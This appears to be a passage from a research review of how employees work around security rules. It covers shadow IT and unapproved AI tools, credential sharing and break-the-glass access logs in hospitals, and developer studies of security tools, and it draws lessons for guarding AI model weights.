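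A company must hear about workarounds before it can learn from them, and the participants in these studies spoke under a promise of anonymity. Kirlappos and Sasse proposed keeping a log in which employees would record any rule they had to break in an emergency. The company would not punish them but would check that they had closed the security gap, for example by changing a shared password within two hours. Employees who did not report a breach would risk sanctions. Kirlappos and Sasse stressed that such breaches must stay rare and that the log could not replace usable controls.

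They did not test the proposal. An amnesty might make breaches feel routine, and employees could reasonably doubt that the company would honor it after a serious incident. The threat to punish those who keep quiet would also be weak unless the company could detect unreported breaches, which is hard when workarounds are common.

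## Surveys of unapproved software and services at work

Employees at Kirlappos's second company who shared files through Dropbox were using shadow IT. Surveys can measure shadow IT more easily than most workarounds, because people can tick the programs they use on a list even if they could not say how often they have lent someone a password.

Van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, used four types of shadow IT from earlier work by Mallmann and colleagues. *Unapproved cloud services* are internet services that the IT department has not approved or does not know about. The announcement of *What We Do in the Shadows*, a 2020 talk at the Australian conference PyCon AU, gives the example of engineers who build experimental services on personal Amazon cloud accounts because they can't get permission on the company's systems. *Self-made solutions* are tools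 that employees build on company computers, such as an engineer's script for passing data between two systems that don't connect. *Self-installed applications* are programs that employees add to company computers, such as Wireshark, which displays network traffic. *Self-acquired devices* are employees' own devices, such as a personal laptop on which an engineer tests code.

A software allowlist like those proposed for weight enclaves would stop self-installed applications and home-made scripts from running there. It would not affect an engineer's own laptop or cloud account, so keeping weights off those depends on egress control.

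### Shadow IT in a Dutch consultancy

Van Acken and colleagues studied the Dutch branch of a professional services firm with more than 5,000 employees. They invited 2,000 of them to take part in spring 2023, analysed 450 completed questionnaires and interviewed 32 people. The table gives the share of respondents who used each type of software at least once, for each of three situations.

| Type | Client projects | General work | Personal use |
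|---|---|---|---|
| Self-installed applications | 64% | 46% | 52% |
| Unapproved cloud services | 28% | 19% | 48% |
| Self-made solutions | 20% | 12% | 10% |

Another 24% used private devices or personal email for work. The 64% may overstate how many people broke a rule. The firm's policy was that staff should use the tools it provided, but its computers let them install other software after typing in a justification.

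Departments and ranks differed little. Management used more unapproved conferencing tools than other departments and support staff used fewer, probably because managers meet clients who choose the program. Senior managers also used more of these tools than juniors, and middle managers stood out for their use of data analysis and networking tools. The use of self-made solutions and private devices did not differ significantly between groups. Van Acken and colleagues ran a separate test for each kind of tool, situation and grouping, so a few of the differences they found may be due to chance.

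In the interviews, ten people said they used unapproved tools because the approved ones lacked a function they needed, and eight because they already knew the unapproved ones. Five described getting around an obstacle such as a blocked website. The firm had a procedure for getting a tool approved, but few employees used it. One manager said going to IT meant entering "a negotiation you need to win", since a refusal would leave a client's project without the tool.

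Van Acken and colleagues identified ten mindsets in these interviews, the first four cautious and the other six risk-taking. One person could hold several.

| Mindset | Typical attitude | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence avoidance | Think first about what could go wrong | 17 |
| Knowledge-based conservatism | I know enough about technology to be careful | 8 |
| Risk transfer | The client wants this tool, so the client should bear the risk | 8 |
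| Cautious seasoned judgement | I have seen what a data breach is like | 4 |
| Common sense fallacy | Everyone knows what is safe, so we needn't discuss it | 11 |
| Illusion of sufficiency | The firm supplies everything, so this doesn't concern me | 6 |
| Misguided sense of protection | The firm would detect anything dangerous | 6 |
| Performance-driven rule bending | The client's deadline comes first | 5 |
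| Longevity-based invincibility | We have used this for years without trouble | 5 |
| Cost-driven compromise | It's free | 4 |

These results suggest that friction explains only part of shadow IT. Just five people were willing to bend the rules to meet a deadline, the behaviour that the compliance budget predicts best. Mistaken beliefs were more common, and a faster official tool would not correct them.

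The study also describes an *awareness-action gap*, in which employees know the risks of shadow IT but use it anyway. Of the 32 interviewees, 23 mentioned data leaks and 14 mentioned malicious software. But 17 did not know the firm's policy on shadow IT, and two began to realise only during the interview that they might be breaking it. These people lacked knowledge of the rule rather than the will to act on it. The size of the gap is unknown because the survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not match interview answers with the tools people had reported using.

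IT staff made up 1.8% of the survey respondents (about eight people) and none of the interviewees, so the study offers almost no evidence about engineers.

### Unapproved AI tools

More recent surveys ask about AI tools, which have spread quickly as shadow IT because anyone can open a chatbot in a browser, often for free. The largest, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), the university team that led the survey, recruited people from representative online panels between November 2024 and January 2025.

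Of the employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools that their employer provided, so at least 12% used both. In the survey, 44% admitted to using AI in ways that went against policies or guidelines, including 13% who answered "rarely" when asked how often.

Violations such as uploading sensitive company information were most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that bans may therefore be ineffective, but this comparison can't show that because it covers only people who use AI. If a company bans AI and 80 of its 100 AI users stop, the other 20 are all breaking the rule, so the violation rate among remaining users is 100% even though the ban stopped most people. A company may also have banned AI because its staff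 were already misusing it.

Some evidence favours having a policy. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people who used ChatGPT for work and found that those whose employers had AI policies knew more about protecting privacy when they used it, though their knowledge was still poor overall.

The best national survey comes from Germany and was funded by the federal labour ministry. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,410 interviews, weighted to represent employees who pay social insurance. About a tenth of the people they contacted took part, and weighting may not fully correct for that. They found that 64% of employees used AI tools at work at least occasionally, but only about a third of these users said their employer had introduced their main tool. So roughly 43% of all employees relied mainly on a tool they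 had found for themselves, though their employers had not necessarily forbidden it.

Employers report much less. The digital industry association Bitkom surveyed 604 German companies, and only 8% thought that staff commonly used private AI tools for work, according to Euro Security's *Shadow AI increasingly popular among employees* (2025). Another 17% knew of isolated cases, and a further 17% were unsure but assumed it happened. Employers can't report use they don't know about, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that 61% of respondents in the Melbourne survey had avoided revealing when they used AI.

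Some of the most striking figures come from companies that sell technology. Microsoft and LinkedIn reported in 2024 that 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month, and *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers secretly use banned AI tools. The last two polls appear to come from the technology suppliers Ricoh and PagerDuty. These figures deserve less weight than the academic surveys because vendors benefit when the problem looks large.

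Most of the variation comes from how each survey chose and questioned its respondents.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI | Ever broke an AI policy or guideline | 44% |
| Arntz and colleagues | German employees who use AI | Employer did not introduce the main tool | About 67% |
| Euro Security (Bitkom) | German companies | Private AI tools in common use among staff | 8% |
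| Udinmwen | Office workers | Secret use of banned AI tools | About 67% |

The two results of 67% measure different things, since the German employers may have been happy with the tools their staff had found. Results also depend on how a survey defines AI. heise online's *A quarter of Germans use generative AI at work* gives a much lower figure than the 64% that Arntz and colleagues found, but Arntz and colleagues also counted AI that doesn't generate anything, such as diagnostic software. Employees may also understate their use, even in anonymous surveys.

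### Engineers and developers

A few studies look specifically at technical staff. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry with 212 members of the public. Among those who used AI at work, 55% of the practitioners and 43% of the public did so without their employer's endorsement. Another 22% of the practitioners and 7% of the public used both endorsed and unendorsed tools.

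These practitioners are the respondents most like the staff of an AI company, but the result is only weak evidence that expertise increases shadow IT. Loakman and Lin recruited people through mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and the groups were so small that a gap of 12 percentage points could easily be chance. They also asked whether the employer had "mandated/recommended" the tools, so a tool that the employer merely tolerated counted as unendorsed.

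The German survey is large enough to give a clearer answer. People in IT and science occupations made up 4% of those who did not use AI, 10% of those who had found their main tool themselves and 12% of those whose employer had introduced it. A rough calculation from these shares suggests that about half of all IT and science staff relied mainly on a tool they had found themselves, compared with 43% of all employees. But among AI users, they were slightly less likely than others to rely on such a tool (about 62% against 67%). Technical staff seem more likely to rely on tools they found themselves mainly because they are more likely to use AI.

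The tools an employer supplies also affect whether staff use unapproved ones. *Between Policy and Practice* (Neumann, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people, six of them developers, at three German organisations. At one, a large car manufacturer, staff used ChatGPT without approval, under an informal understanding that developers did so in their "private time". The developers used it less than the managers and coaches did, and already had an approved assistant, GitHub Copilot, in their code editor.

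*Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 109 software engineers, of whom 90% used ChatGPT and 28% used internal company tools. In separate interviews, people at larger companies described policies that prohibited public AI models. Some of the 90% were therefore likely breaking a rule, but the survey did not cover whether employers had approved each tool.

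Skill can also make people more cautious, as it did for the eight consultants with knowledge-based conservatism, but it does not remove the motive to use unapproved tools. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes blind and low-vision software professionals who feared falling behind without AI. Three kept it off their company computers and used it on personal laptops. They knew enough to avoid the employer's devices, which left the employer able to see even less of what they did.

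### A risk or a source of innovation

Security specialists tend to regard shadow IT as a risk because a company can't monitor or update software it doesn't know about. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with critical infrastructure, warns that personal accounts and consumer tools make AI use harder to audit, including its use for writing and reviewing software. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 IBM study in which data breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with high levels of shadow AI. This is only a correlation, and organisations that overlook unapproved AI may also have weak security in other ways.

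Shadow IT can be useful because employees often notice what they need before the IT department does. Van Acken and colleagues cite research by Pinto and co-authors in which shadow IT and workarounds improved individual performance. Universities have an especially great need for unusual tools. *The Unknown Unknown*, by Van Acken, Gadellaa and colleagues, attributes the variety of shadow IT there to the flexible needs of researchers, educators and students.

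Evidence on AI tools only partly supports this case. In the German survey, more people used AI informally, but those whose employer had introduced their main tool used AI more often and reported larger productivity gains. Employers may introduce AI first where it is most useful, which would produce the same pattern.

Much of the disagreement is about who bears the risk, since most of the damage from a leak falls on the organisation rather than the employee. With ordinary documents, an organisation might reasonably tolerate some experiments with unapproved tools and approve the useful ones. This is a poor approach for model weights, because a single failed experiment could leak them permanently. An AI company could instead let researchers try new tools on models whose weights are already public.

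### When the organisation supplies the tool

Staff may keep using an unapproved tool even when their employer offers an approved equivalent. The Dutch consultancy had well-supported cloud storage, yet staff still used outside storage services for work, perhaps because they used them at home. One of Neumann and colleagues' three organisations, a consulting company with eight employees, licensed ChatGPT, but some staff still used private accounts for sensitive topics to keep that data separate. This was shadow security, prompted by a worry that the paid licence did not address.

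The particle physics laboratory CERN built its own replacement for Dropbox. Mościcki and Lamanna (2014), in *Prototyping a file sharing and synchronization service with Owncloud*, reported that about 4,500 computers on CERN's network had connected to Dropbox in a single working day. They took this as a sign that CERN lacked a service its staff needed, and planned one called CERNBox. They thought its success would depend mainly on convenience and compatibility with every major operating system, and wanted setup to be trivial.

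CERNBox grew from 4,074 users in January 2016 to 8,411 a year later, including physicists and engineers, according to CERN (2017). By 2022 it had about 40,000, according to CERN's *CERNBox Service Guide*. Some of the later growth was involuntary, because CERN moved all users' files to CERNBox from an older system between 2019 and 2022.

These figures show that people will use a convenient official service, but not whether they stopped using Dropbox. To find out, CERN would have to repeat its original count of computers connecting to Dropbox. Similarly, an AI company that gives researchers a faster way to inspect checkpoints would need to count the stray copies on ordinary servers before and after the change to see whether there were fewer.

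## Observation and access logs in hospitals

Counts of stray copies and of connections to Dropbox measure what people do rather than what they tell an interviewer. Much of the best evidence of this kind comes from hospitals. Clinicians are highly skilled and often do urgent work. They share computers and move between patients' rooms, corridor workstations and mobile carts many times a shift. Because patient records are sensitive, most electronic record systems log who opened which record and when. Researchers can therefore watch some workarounds on the ward and count others in the logs.

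### What researchers saw on the wards

For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, along with 19 security specialists, IT managers and IT staff. They held focus groups, collected reports from medical discussion lists, and shadowed clinicians.

Researchers found passwords on sticky notes throughout the hospitals and clinics they visited. Entire units shared a single password for a medical device and taped it to the device. In some emergency departments, staff had written the lock code for the supply room on its door so that no clinician would be stuck outside trying to remember it.

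Staff also defeated timeouts, which lock a computer when its user walks away. At one hospital, clinicians covered the sensors that detected whether anyone was there. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep everybody's computers from locking. Physicians have ordered drugs for the wrong person because a colleague's patient was still on the screen, so timeouts protect patients as well as privacy. But logging back in can take a lot of time. One physician, whose dictation system locked after five minutes and took a minute to reopen, estimated that logging in took almost 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day. That would mean nearly 90 logins, so the estimate may be too high, but even half as many would be a heavy burden.

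Koppel and colleagues concluded that hospitals often teach workarounds as correct practice. A junior doctor whose job is to keep the computers unlocked learns the workaround as a duty. *Erosion of Digital Professionalism During Medical Students' Core Clinical Clerkships* surveyed about 50 medical students before and after their main year of clinical training. The share who considered it unprofessional to open the record of a patient not in their care without instructions to do so fell from 98% to 71%. About a third had opened such a record themselves, and all of them had seen somebody else do it. Some may have done it out of curiosity, which would not be a workaround. But the pattern was the same for storing patient data on services such as Dropbox, which 34% had done, all after seeing others do it.

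Observation also revealed security risks whose causes nobody could have found by reading the security rules. At one hospital, nurses had to record the minute at which a patient entered the operating room, which was two minutes' walk from the computer. When nurses kept these records on paper, they wrote down the current time plus two minutes and then set off. The new electronic system did not accept future times, so they left themselves logged in, turned off the monitor, and entered the time when they came back.

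Another hospital's system refused a login if the user was still logged in elsewhere, but did not clearly identify the other computer. A nurse who found she was still logged in after dressing for surgery had to take off her sterile gown or shout for a colleague to log her out. Each rule was reasonable on its own, and the problem became visible only when somebody followed a nurse through a shift.

The study by Koppel and colleagues does not show how common these practices were. It combines their own observations with stories from other colleagues and earlier research, and does not report how many of the people they watched used each workaround. Observers can also miss workarounds. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, researchers never saw anyone share a login, and most interviewees denied doing so, but five members of the support team said it happened.

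### Borrowed logins

News reports, such as Fierce Healthcare's *Security threat*, often state that 73% of medical professionals have used a colleague's password. The figure comes from *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, 2017), in which 220 of 299 respondents (73.6%) said that a colleague had at some time given them login details. The survey did not cover whether respondents had used these details, though the reasons they gave suggest that many had.

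The researchers emailed the four-question survey, in Hebrew, to healthcare staff they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups. They estimated that about 2,500 people saw it. If none of those who didn't respond had ever received a colleague's login, the true share of people who had would be only 9%. That is very unlikely, but people who had received one may well have been more willing to answer.

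The reasons differed greatly between groups of staff. The table gives the share of each group who chose a reason, with the share among all other respondents in brackets.

| Group | Had no account of their own | Account lacked the necessary permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 77% (28%) | 56% (25%) |
| Interns | 83% (33%) | 69% (24%) |
| Nurses | 10% (61%) | 15% (45%) |

Hassidim and colleagues attributed the high figures for students and interns to slow registration. Israeli medical students can change departments as often as every week, so they may start work before their accounts are ready. Busy doctors also delegate tasks that a junior's account does not permit. All 45 residents in the survey had received a colleague's login, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses. Nurses also have limited permissions, but their duties are more precisely defined, so it is easier to match permissions to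 their work. The comparison between groups is somewhat imprecise because a respondent could be describing something from earlier in their career.

Two other surveys asked about using someone else's login. In *The role of undergraduate medical students training in respect for patient confidentiality*, 59.2% of medical students said they had opened patients' records with a professional's login. *Understanding Cybersecurity Practices in Emergency Departments* (Stobert, Barrera and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 347 Canadian doctors and nurses and reported that 53% regularly used a system under someone else's login. But the question was whether they *ever* did this, so the 53% may include people who had done it only once.

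These results resemble those from the energy company, where new staff used colleagues' accounts while they waited for their own. Both sets of results suggest that account sharing depends less on occupation than on whether people must start work before they have access.

### How break-the-glass access works

A hospital cannot predict every record a clinician will need. Residents change departments every 30 days, as Koppel and colleagues noted, but other doctors may still consult them about former patients. Many hospitals therefore provide *break-the-glass access*, emergency access that users can grant themselves and that the system records for later review. The name refers to breaking the glass on a fire alarm, according to *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*.

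In 2009, the São João hospital in Porto, Portugal, introduced a Break The Glass system for reports containing genetic information, which Portuguese law reserves for a defined group of specialists. *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes how it works. When a doctor outside the group tries to open a report, a window explains the law and the possible consequences of going ahead. The doctor can then cancel or choose a reason for continuing: belonging to the authorised group, needing the report urgently, or something else, which the doctor types in. If the doctor continues, the report opens and the log keeps the doctor's name and reason. Systems of this type can also alert a supervisor, who decides whether the access was justified.

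Some hospitals add further safeguards. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a thesis on access to Norwegian patient records, reports that common ones include making users retype their password, opening only part of the record at a time and ending access after a set period.

### When the exception becomes routine

Break-the-glass access protects privacy only if somebody can review its use, and that depends on people using it rarely. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital's record system and found that staff bypassed the normal rules too often for this to be an exception, and that the log was too large to audit.

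Røstad later studied eight hospitals in central Norway, whose system allowed two kinds of exception to the normal access rules, one for emergencies and one for ordinary, legitimate work that the rules failed to cover. Hystad reports that in one month staff used the emergency exception 67 times and the general one 54,096 times, and that the general one accounted for 17% of all record views. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, the general exception accounted for about 15% of opened documents.

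*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a much higher Norwegian figure, with staff authorising their own access to about half of 100,000 patient records. The figures are compatible because this one is a share of records and the lower one is a share of views. If staff open a record ten times, once through an exception, the record counts fully towards the share of records, but only one of its ten views counts towards the share of views.

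If it takes a reviewer ten minutes to check whether an access was justified, checking the 67 emergencies would take about 11 hours. Checking the 54,096 general exceptions would take about 9,000 hours, or a month's work for about 56 people. A nosy employee who read a neighbour's record would probably go unnoticed using the general exception, but would run a much greater risk of being caught using the emergency one.

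Routine use also makes the stated reasons less informative. At Rikshospitalet, a third of the heaviest users of the general exception did not consciously choose a reason from the list. In Porto, one frequent user claimed urgency in 134 of 137 cases, and another claimed to belong to the authorised group all 131 times. The largest example is *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, 2015), which analysed a year of logs from a hospital in Buenos Aires, covering 20.5 million accesses. About 15% of these required a justification, or more than 8,000 a day. When users typed their own reason, 52% of the entries were nonsense or unclear abbreviations. Over the year, users typed reasons less often and increasingly chose "patient under my care", which took only two clicks.

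Nurses also work around the cabinets that dispense medicines on hospital wards. They can override a cabinet to get a drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes nurses habitually doing this when there is no urgency, partly because of queues and confusion about the rules. Thompson, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Your imaging may be stone-cold normal, but if they look sick*, recount a death in 2017 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. Persistent faults in the cabinets had led the unit involved to make overrides its standard procedure. A nurse looking for a sedative chose from an ambiguous list and gave the patient a fatal dose of a paralysing drug.

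A warning can still change behaviour when users see it often. Of 5,608 attempts by people outside Porto's authorised group, 45% ended at the warning. Ferreira and colleagues could not tell how many of the people who stopped were merely curious and how many were doctors who went without a report they needed. The log counted attempts rather than people, so some may have tried again.

Access logs can deter hospital staff from reading information they need. Hystad cites two Norwegian surveys on this. In one, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once left information unread that they should have read, because the log would record it. In the other, 14.7% agreed at least partly that logging had stopped them from reading information they should have read.

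### Better rules and better review

Most exceptions in these logs came from rules that did not fit the work. In Porto, 91% of the attempts to open genetic reports came from people outside the authorised group. The reason users typed most often, in 525 cases, was that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. Letting doctors open the results of tests they had ordered would have prevented at least 17% of the break-the-glass accesses. Røstad similarly concluded in *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) that hospitals should base access on the process of caring for a patient.

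The Buenos Aires hospital already did this to some extent. It interviewed staff before writing its rules, which covered 85% of accesses. For example, a family doctor who had seen a patient in the past 180 days did not have to give a reason. Even the typed reasons, despite all the nonsense, helped the hospital find legitimate needs it had overlooked, such as those of nutrition and billing staff. Alassia and colleagues planned to add these to the rules and then restrict access further, but did not report the results.

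Software can also reduce the number of accesses that people need to review. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, looked for an explanation of each access in the hospital's other data, such as an appointment between the doctor and the patient. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), such explanations covered over 94% of accesses. At a big hospital like Rikshospitalet, where staff looked up records more than a million times in October 2010, the remaining 6% would still have been about 60,000 accesses to review in that month.

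A pilot at Oslo University Hospital, which includes Rikshospitalet, reduced the number of look-ups to review much further by searching for suspicious patterns. The software scored 7.3 million look-ups and gave 150 of them an especially high score. Managers followed up 29. This made review feasible, but Hystad does not report how many of the 29 were misuse, or how much misuse the software missed.

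### Badges and single sign-on

Better rules do not make logging in faster. Hospitals have tried to speed it up with badges that staff tap on a reader, and with *single sign-on*, which lets a user log in once and then open several systems.

Thompson and colleagues interviewed 12 American clinicians and surveyed 303 clinicians in the United States, Britain and Canada, more than half of them nurses. They asked the survey respondents how each way of logging in affected care.

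| Way of logging in | Share who said it impedes care |
|---|---|
| Badge | 6% |
| Fingerprint or other biometric check | 7% |
| Password | 18% |
| Two-factor authentication | 37% |
| No login required | 43% |

The last figure suggests that clinicians did not simply dislike security, since more of them objected to having no login at all than to any of the security controls. One physician praised badges because a single tap brought back the screen exactly as it had been. A nurse in the same study described a computer logging everyone out during an emergency after nobody had touched it for a few minutes, and suggested an emergency button to keep it open.

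These are opinions, and Thompson and colleagues did not time any logins. If tapping a badge took five seconds, the physician with the dictation system would spend under eight minutes a day on 90 logins instead of 90 minutes, but that saving is hypothetical. New systems can also slow people down at first. Stobert and colleagues describe research by Heckle on a hospital that introduced single sign-on and had to train its staff extensively to restore their earlier productivity, partly because they were used to getting around the old logins.

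A badge also doesn't help an intern who has no account. In the Canadian survey, 34% of respondents said their emergency department used tap cards, yet borrowed logins were common. Hassidim and colleagues warned that staff might leave cards for one another just as they share passwords. They instead proposed letting juniors take a single action with full permissions while the system notifies a senior doctor. This is another form of break-the-glass access, so it would work only if juniors rarely needed it.

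### A patient's need and a researcher's deadline

A clinician who breaks a security rule can often point to a patient who needs help immediately, whereas a machine learning researcher who opens a stray copy of a checkpoint usually has only a deadline to meet. AI companies might therefore see far fewer workarounds than hospitals do.

The Norwegian logs give reason to doubt that. Staff used the general exception about 800 times as often as the emergency one, so most exceptions arose from ordinary work that did not fit the rules. Stobert and colleagues found that security problems in emergency departments closely resembled those elsewhere in hospitals. At the energy company, where no lives were at stake, a deadline was enough for many employees to choose a risky way of sharing files. A researcher whose role does not give them access to a checkpoint they need to debug is in much the same position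 as the Porto doctors who could not open the results of their own tests.

Most safety-critical systems deny access in case of doubt, but hospitals allow it because a missing record can kill a patient. An AI company can usually refuse access reasonably, since the typical result is a late answer. It also has a stronger reason to refuse, because reviewing the access later cannot undo the leak of a checkpoint, whereas a hospital can discipline an employee who reads a record without justification, and the information may go no further. Break-the-glass access therefore seems reasonable for inspecting a checkpoint inside the protected environment, but not for copying one out of it.

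Some hospital workarounds are less likely at an AI company. Researchers with their own laptops have little reason to tape a password to a shared machine or hand a logged-in session to the next person. Borrowing an account is more likely, because new researchers may also have to start work before they have access.

An AI company's main advantage over a hospital is that far fewer people need access. If 40 researchers each used an exception once a week, the log would gain about 170 entries a month. At ten minutes each, one reviewer could check them all in under 30 hours.

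## Experiments and field studies with software developers

*Developer-centred usable security* is the study of how programmers use security tools. Its central claim is that expertise in software does not remove the effects of a badly designed security tool. This gives reason to doubt that machine learning researchers, who write software for a living, would cope with awkward security tools better than clinicians do. Green and Smith's early paper "Developers are not the enemy" echoes the title of Adams and Sasse's paper on passwords. Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, point out that programmers' mistakes can also do more damage than other people's. For example, a programmer who stores passwords badly endangers every user's account, not just the one that a weak password would expose.

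Most of these studies are about mistakes rather than workarounds, since the participants had no security rule to break. They are still relevant because confusing instructions and slow tools cause friction as well as mistakes.

Programmers rely heavily on *libraries*, packages of ready-made code that they use through a set of commands called an API. Some APIs have blindspots, which are features whose security consequences are easy to overlook. *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (Brun, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested 129 developers on 22 APIs for the programming language Python. Blindspots made the developers worse at working out how an API behaved. An earlier experiment with 109 Java developers had the same result.

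### Five encryption libraries

Acar, Backes and colleagues compared five Python encryption libraries in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017). They recruited programmers through the code-sharing site GitHub, randomly assigned each a library and set short tasks, such as creating an encryption key and storing it safely. The instructions described an app for people collecting evidence of crimes in dangerous places, so participants knew that security mattered. Of the 256 people in the final analysis, 77% programmed as at least part of their main job.

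The table compares each library with PyCrypto, the most popular, on the simpler set of tasks. A figure of 2 means twice PyCrypto's odds, where odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures.

| Library | Designed to be easy to use | Odds of working code | Odds that working code was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.26 | 2.2 |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.7 | 19 |
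| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.6 | 11 |
| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10 | 25 |

The figures of 1.6, 1.7 and 2.2 are close enough to 1 that they could be due to chance, but the others are not. The three libraries designed for ease of use led to much more secure code, largely because they left programmers fewer technical choices to get wrong.

Keyczar had the best results for security and the worst for working code. Its documentation was so poor that one participant left the comment "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad" in giant letters. People assigned Keyczar or M2Crypto were about half as likely as PyCrypto users to finish the study. Employees can't leave a job as easily as participants can leave a study, but they can switch to another tool. Acar and colleagues excluded 26 people for not using their assigned library. A very secure tool may therefore protect little if the people who need it give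 up on it.

Experience with Python did not predict whether developers' code worked or was secure. Developers with a security background seemed to write more secure code, but that result could be chance. Web searches had a clearer influence. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an outdated encryption method, and nine of them mentioned web pages that contained insecure code. Nobody using M2Crypto chose an insecure method, probably because the top search results for that library used a modern one.

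In 78 of 396 cases, participants believed that their code was secure when it was not. People who make this mistake are unlikely to ask for help, and threatening to punish them would not change their behaviour, because they think they have already complied.

### Whether anyone asked for security

In a 2017 study, Naiakshina and colleagues examined whether programmers think of security in the first place. Twenty computer science students spent up to eight hours writing the registration page for a social network. The researchers asked half of them to store users' passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use.

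Secure storage requires *hashing*, a calculation that turns a password into a string of characters from which the password is very hard to recover. None of the ten students who were not asked for security hashed the passwords. Of the ten who were asked, four met the industry standard, three made weaker attempts and three stored the passwords as plain text.

Security knowledge did not distinguish the students who stored passwords securely from those who did not. The student who reported the least knowledge, 8 points on a scale from 4 to 28, wrote secure password code, though the registration page did not work. This student had been asked for security and had a toolkit with a ready-made function for it. Another student with the same toolkit reported 23 points, the joint highest score, but had not been asked for security and stored the passwords as plain text. In a pilot study, some students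 went back and secured their code after a questionnaire mentioned password security, so they evidently knew how.

Many students said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up and hiring 43 freelance programmers for €100 or €200. They excluded one who guessed that the job was a study. Counting even outdated hashing methods, 13 of the 21 freelancers whose instructions asked for secure storage hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 whose instructions did not.

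Across two student studies, the figures had been 12 of 20 and none of 20. Having a real client may have helped a little, but an explicit request helped much more. The freelancers' years of Java experience made no detectable difference, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one. An earlier experiment with 307 GitHub users, which Naiakshina and colleagues cite, found that programming experience did affect security. Experience may therefore still help, but the evidence shows that it is no substitute for a clear request and a good tool.

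The freelancers also gave unreliable accounts of their own habits. Thirty said they stored passwords securely even without instructions, but 14 of them had first submitted insecure code.

### Lack of knowledge and unwillingness

When 18 freelancers submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the "company" asked them to store the passwords securely, and all of them changed their code. Four then met the industry standard, so they had only needed to be asked. Eight used weak or outdated hashing. The other six used reversible methods, including Base64, which only rewrites text in a different set of characters. One freelancer who used Base64 said the result was "very tough to decrypt".

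The request changed the code those 14 people wrote but did not make it properly secure. They needed an example to copy or a tool that made the right choice for them. The 2017 study did not find any popular web toolkit that stored passwords securely by default. A company could fill that gap with secure defaults on its own platform. Advice at the right moment can also help. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an experiment with 53 GitHub users in which 73% of those who received a security warning with advice improved their insecure code.

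Unwillingness is harder to observe, but the job offers provide a clue.

| Payment | Accepted when the offer asked for security | Accepted when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 11 of 31 (35%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| €200 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |

At the lower payment, a request for security seems to have put many freelancers off, and doubling the payment removed most of the difference. Another freelancer requested €20 more for the extra work when asked to secure the passwords. The compliance budget would predict this. However, some who declined may have doubted their ability rather than thought the payment too low.

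Training can help a programmer who does not know how to store passwords securely, but one who knows how and has no time needs a quicker method or more time instead. Stray checkpoints on an AI company's ordinary servers could have either cause. If researchers didn't realise that a temporary copy counted as a copy, a reminder when they export the file might be enough. If they knew the rule but could not wait three days, the reminder would only give them another step to get through.

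### Why programmers ignore security tools or switch them off

*Static analysis* tools search code for faults without running it. For the 2013 paper *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at a large company. All 20 thought the tools were worthwhile, but their complaints suggest how people come to ignore a tool they approve of.

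Fourteen participants criticised the tools' output, which could run to thousands of warnings, many of them false alarms. If a tool produces 100 warnings, each takes five minutes to check, and ten are genuine, the developer spends 50 minutes for every real fault found. If half the warnings were genuine, the developer would spend ten minutes per fault. The warnings are also hard to check because many tools do not explain well enough what is wrong or what to do about it, according to 19 participants.

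Late warnings take longer to deal with than early ones because a developer who has just written a line remembers what it was for, but a week later has to work it out again. Slow tools also make developers wait, and one participant said of them, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it". Participants disagreed about when warnings should appear. Some wanted them while typing, and others preferred them when they built the program, at a natural stopping point.

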